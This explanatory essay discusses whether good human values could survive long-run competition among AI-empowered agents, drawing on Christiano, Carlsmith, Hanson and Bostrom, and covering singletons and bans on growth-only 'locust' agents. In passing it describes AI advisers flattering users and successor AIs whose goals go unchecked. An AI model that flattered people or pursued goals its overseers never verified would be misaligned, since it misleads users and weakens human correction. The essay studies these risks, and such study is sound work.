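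Users also need alternatives they can switch to. Greenblatt proposes requiring AI companies to give outside firms enough access to retrain the companies' models. Those firms could then compete to offer versions that serve users better, while the original company still earned money from its model. Independent inspectors would check that the access was real, and separate safeguards would block uses such as making biological weapons. One reader objected that this wouldn't help if companies kept their most advanced models to themselves. Partly to address this problem, Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often.

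The freedom to switch advisers could make flattery worse if people chose the one that made them feel best. Published results from independent tests would give people a better basis for choosing and give an honest company something to advertise.

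## Could good values lose even if everyone had aligned AI?

If those safeguards work and everybody has a capable, honest and loyal AI adviser, people might expect their values to survive any competition, because their AI could do whatever a ruthless rival's AI could do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy to win. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. In the AI version, groups with good values copy their rivals' strategies, so if they start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end with about 99 per cent.

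Powerful AI could still serve human values even if human labour became almost worthless. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but his goal comes from the parents' love for their children.

### Waiting to spend

Suppose two groups each start with 1 unit of wealth and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its return on things it values, such as art and leisure, so its wealth grows by only 8 per cent a year. After 100 years the saver has about 13,800 units and the spender about 2,200, or 14 per cent of the total. The spender would hold half if it had postponed its spending until then.

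The spender could also have bought more of what it cares about by waiting. It spends about 550 units over the century and has 2,200 left, or 2,750 in total. If it had waited, it would have had five times as much to spend. If every group reasons like this, they all invest the same way and grow at the same rate, whatever they plan to do with the money. In Price equation terms, growth and values no longer vary together, so selection has no effect on values. Each group's values make a difference only once it starts to spend.

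The people who live during those 100 years get no art or leisure. But spending on their basic needs doesn't have to grow with the group's wealth. If the second group keeps spending the same amount as in its first year, it still ends up with 44 per cent of the total. A patient group can therefore afford to keep people alive and fairly comfortable, as long as it doesn't raise their standard of living as it gets richer.

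A loyal adviser can explain this arithmetic, but if its user would rather spend the money, it will presumably let them. An AI that cares only about the distant future has no such user. If most people care little about what happens in a thousand years, those who do care will have more influence over it, and they may include AIs whose goals nobody else shares.

### Where copying fails

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which copying could fail, even for people whose AI does exactly what they want.

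An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy a plan that depends on lying. This is a small disadvantage where fraud ruins a reputation, but it could be a large one in a war, where nobody enforces the rules.

Sometimes an agent could copy the winning strategy only by causing the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose the fastest-growing economy were one whose workers suffer terribly. A group that cares about suffering would have to either grow more slowly or cause a great deal of suffering in the hope of a better future. Many people expect free societies to win such contests because such societies have done well for the past century or so. Carlsmith considers that weak evidence, since people have tried few of the possible political systems.

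Groups that care about people must also protect them. By the arithmetic above, feeding them takes few resources, but they are vulnerable to biological attack. An engineered virus could kill everyone in a city and leave its machines running. A rival with no people of its own could threaten to release one with no reason to fear the same threat in return.

Every group also has to decide how carefully to check that its successors share its values. Suppose a careful group takes 11 months to design and test each new generation of AI, while a careless one takes ten, and each generation makes its owners 50 per cent richer. If they start out equal, the careful group has 40 per cent of their combined wealth after nine years and less than 2 per cent after 92. The careless group's original values may also be lost, because nobody checked that its successors shared them. Competition favours the values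 of agents who are happy to hand power to any successor, whatever it wants. The gap between the groups would close if checking took almost no time, or if designers ran out of improvements to make.

Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. A movement that promises its followers wealth and victory might recruit faster than one that asks them to care about strangers, even if both had good AI advisers to help write their appeals. Kinder values could equally have the advantage, since most people would rather live among kind neighbours than cruel ones.

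Agents that reflect less may move faster. A group that asks whether its strategy causes suffering may have to change course, while a rival that never asks can carry on. A comment on Carlsmith's talk applies this to a race to launch spacecraft. A civilisation alone in the universe could think for a thousand years before leaving home and lose almost none of the galaxies within its reach. But if a rival leaves the same planet first and travels at the same speed, it arrives first everywhere. The cautious group could launch at once and order its ships to wait for instructions before building anything, but it would then have to trust the ships to obey orders that arrived much later.

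These failures don't always favour bad values. Carlsmith admits that he chooses the rival each time, and a real rival might have scruples or dependants of its own. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over good ones, but it is much less clear whether competition will produce such values.

### A rival that wants only growth

Carlsmith worries most about locust-like values, whose holders want only to consume and expand. Most agents want resources for some other purpose. A locust-like agent would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, but even an AI that cares only about paper clips wouldn't, because it needs some metal left at the end.

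In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith and his interviewer discussed a contest between people who love gardening and an industrial swarm that wants only to expand. Sensible gardeners would build factories first and plant gardens once they had secured some land, but that plan fails if the fastest way to take land also ruins it.

Suppose two groups can each reach 100 stars, but racing burns 60 of each group's stars as fuel. If gardeners race against paper-clip makers, each group ends up with 40 usable stars. If both slow down, each keeps all 100, so they have good reason to make a deal. A locust, however, counts the 60 burned stars as a success. It has no interest in saving them, and slowing down would delay the growth it wants. The gardeners could offer it some of their own stars, but it would burn those too in order to expand.

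So no bargain can stop the burning. The two sides might still agree on a border if a war would slow the locust down. But the gardeners would negotiate from a weak position, because war destroys things they want to keep, and the locust would have every reason to break the agreement once it was strong enough.

Agents that want only growth can emerge without anyone creating them on purpose. People often come to value a means for its own sake, like a founder who wanted money to build a school and ends up just wanting money. When that change helps a company or an AI to grow, selection favours it. Aligned AI doesn't prevent this, because an AI that faithfully serves a principal who wants only growth will pursue only growth.

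### The race for the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how such a race might unfold. Settlers land at a star, use its resources to multiply, and launch ships towards other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights beyond the frontier, so each star belongs to whoever lands there first.

Suppose that, on average, two of the ships from each star survive to settle new ones. Settlers could then leave earlier with fewer ships and still keep up their numbers. Those who did so would pull ahead and take the next stars. This continues until, at the front, only one ship from each star survives on average. If a colony there launches a million ships, an average of 999,999 fail to settle a new star. The settlers have put everything they could have used for cities or art into speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks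 mostly untouched.

Carlsmith uses this race as an example of negative-sum competition. The description fits settlers who want to do something with the stars, since they would all gain from a deal to go slower. But in Hanson's model, selection also changes what the settlers want, and those at the frontier come to care mainly about staying there. If descendants who fall behind keep the same preferences, they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. After enough generations, the settlers no longer want the deal their ancestors would have accepted.

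An agreement may therefore be possible only if it is made early enough. Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era might end when the first ships leave, because it would be very hard to catch a ship travelling at close to the speed of light and enforce the agreement.

Selection might not go so far. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short trips and so go through many generations. Settlers who travelled much further on each trip would need few generations and limited resources. If a group started with half of everything and grew 2 per cent less than its rivals each generation, it would still have 47 per cent after five generations.

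The race also has an end, because the universe is expanding and ships from Earth could only ever reach a limited number of galaxies. A group that wants to build happy societies could send out the same ships as a locust, with a few extra instructions to follow later. If carrying those instructions slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. This works only if the fastest method of travel leaves resources to build with.

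### Could good values hold their ground?

An attacker would have to send its forces across the enormous distances between stars, so whoever settled a star first might be able to defend it with a small part of its resources. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

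That estimate seems to assume that locusts would take everything if attack were easier and almost nothing if defence were easier. But defence protects whoever arrives first. If the locusts reached half the galaxies before anyone else, the loss would be at least half even if defence were easy, and the expected loss would be 60 per cent. Easy defence would also make it harder to rescue the victims of a cruel society.

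Some weapons might destroy even well-defended territory. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, in which a small region of space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light. According to another comment on the talk, if this could be triggered deliberately, even a group with few resources could destroy everything. Groups with good values would then have to prevent anyone, anywhere, from triggering it, however well they could defend their own stars.

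Competition might also stop affecting values. Human values change partly because people die and their children disagree with them. An AI could copy its goals into its successors and compare several copies to correct any errors. If AIs with different goals could all do this using few resources, and were all willing to wait before using the rest, the initial mix of values would last, including the bad ones.

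Copying an AI's goals into its successor may not be easy, however, because today's AI models have no single part where developers can read off those goals. An AI that designs a much cleverer successor may also struggle to tell what the successor's goals are. As long as checking takes effort, agents that skip the checks will have an advantage.

### How bad would a locust world be?

The winners of a very long competition might be more appealing than the word "locust" suggests. Real locusts strip the fields they feed on, and a cancer kills its host. Carlsmith told ForeCast that anything able to win a contest between galaxies would have to be far more intelligent than that and plan much further ahead. He said it would understand the universe and build astonishing machines.

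Such beings might also be conscious, if consciousness comes with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and the world, but nobody knows whether it does. Even if they were conscious, they could be miserable, so consciousness alone wouldn't make the locust world good. They might cooperate, since cooperation is often in their interest. Carlsmith is less hopeful that they would be kind to the weak, who have little to offer in return.

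Competition helped produce the values people have now, as Millidge argues, but more competition won't necessarily preserve them. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith imagined a small fish that gives rise to a medium-sized fish, which could then give rise to a big fish that would eat the medium-sized one. The medium-sized fish can be glad the process produced it and still want the process to stop there.

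Great intelligence might not protect good values either, even if moral truths exist and intelligent minds tend to discover them. Carlsmith compares morality to mathematics. Being right about mathematics usually makes a mind more powerful, but if being wrong about one branch gave minds an advantage, enough selection could produce brilliant minds that were wrong about that branch. Selection could likewise produce minds that are wrong about morality, or that know what is right but are too weakly motivated to do it.

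He thinks unlimited competition has a high enough chance of ending really badly that people shouldn't just let it continue. He doesn't claim to know that a locust world would be terrible, since it might resemble nature today, which some people find wonderful and others horrifying.

### A single decision-maker

If no bargain will stop a locust, somebody has to prevent it from arising or from growing too strong. The most complete way to do this is through a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. By this definition, a government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

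A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise leaves people alone. It might also have no ruler. Bostrom suggests that a moral code could serve as a singleton if its followers gave one another preferential treatment. Suppose following the code lowers an agent's payoff by 2 a year, while the preferential treatment adds 10 if everyone follows the code and proportionately less if fewer do. Once more than a fifth of agents follow it, the rest gain by joining. AI agents that could inspect one another and make binding deals might find such a code easier to enforce. But a locust strong enough to need nothing from the others would have no reason to join.

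A singleton could end arms races and divide up the stars before anyone raced for them. It could also change which traits help agents grow, for instance by taxing locusts until they grew no faster than anyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations.

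The main danger of a singleton is that nobody could correct it. When an ordinary state ruins its economy or mistreats its people, other states may overtake it or invade. Its people may also leave, or see a better example abroad and demand change. With a singleton, there would be no other states to make this possible. If it turned bad, so would the whole civilisation, and Bostrom warns that surveillance and mind control could make this permanent. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start a disastrous war.

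A singleton could do great harm without being cruel. Had a world authority made the moral beliefs of 1700 permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. Carlsmith told ForeCast that present-day morality is also incoherent and needs to keep developing. He worries that limits on competition could leave institutions stagnant, with no rivals to hold them to account. Bostrom answers that a good singleton could keep many different societies within it. That would preserve some variety and experimentation, but only as long as the singleton allowed it.

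### Banning only the most dangerous competitors

A narrower approach would ban the creation of "locusts", agents whose only goal is growth, and leave most other competition alone, such as bakers competing over bread or scientists over discoveries. The ban would be easier to introduce before any locusts had power, while nearly everyone still had a reason to support it. If a locust arose anyway, the other agents could form a coalition against it. Carlsmith's interviewer on ForeCast suggested this, and Carlsmith thought it was plausible.

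Enforcing the ban could still require a great deal of control. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a locust in any year. On average, one would appear every year without a ban, and one every century with a ban that prevents 99 per cent of cases. The enforcers would therefore have to find locusts while they were small. They might have to inspect every large computer, or limit how fast anybody's armies and space colonies could grow.

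They would also have to decide who counted as a locust. Many companies, governments and religions value their own growth to some degree, and a ruler could apply the label to any opponent who became too successful. Carlsmith regrets choosing the word because it makes a rival sound like a pest. He compares the policy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

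Selection can happen wherever things vary and copy themselves, including within a company or among the parts of a single AI, so even very strict controls might miss some of it. The most pessimistic people think that stopping it would require totalitarian control at every level of society. But people already allow many kinds of competition and forbid a few, such as settling business disputes by violence. A ban would need to cover only the kinds that reward agents for giving up good values, if people could tell which those were.

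Restraint at home could also leave humanity weaker if it met aliens who had not restrained themselves. Carlsmith suspects life is so rare that no one else is within reach.

Both fears are about mistakes that people might never be able to undo. Nobody could restore a galaxy that locusts had burned, and a tyranny that controlled every army and computer could stay in power indefinitely. Nobody knows how easily settlers could defend a star or how often locusts would arise, so it makes sense to start with limits that people can later relax. For example, governments could agree not to launch any self-copying spacecraft for 50 years. But somebody would have to enforce even this temporary agreement against a group determined to leave, and the enforcer might not want to give up that power when the 50 years were over.
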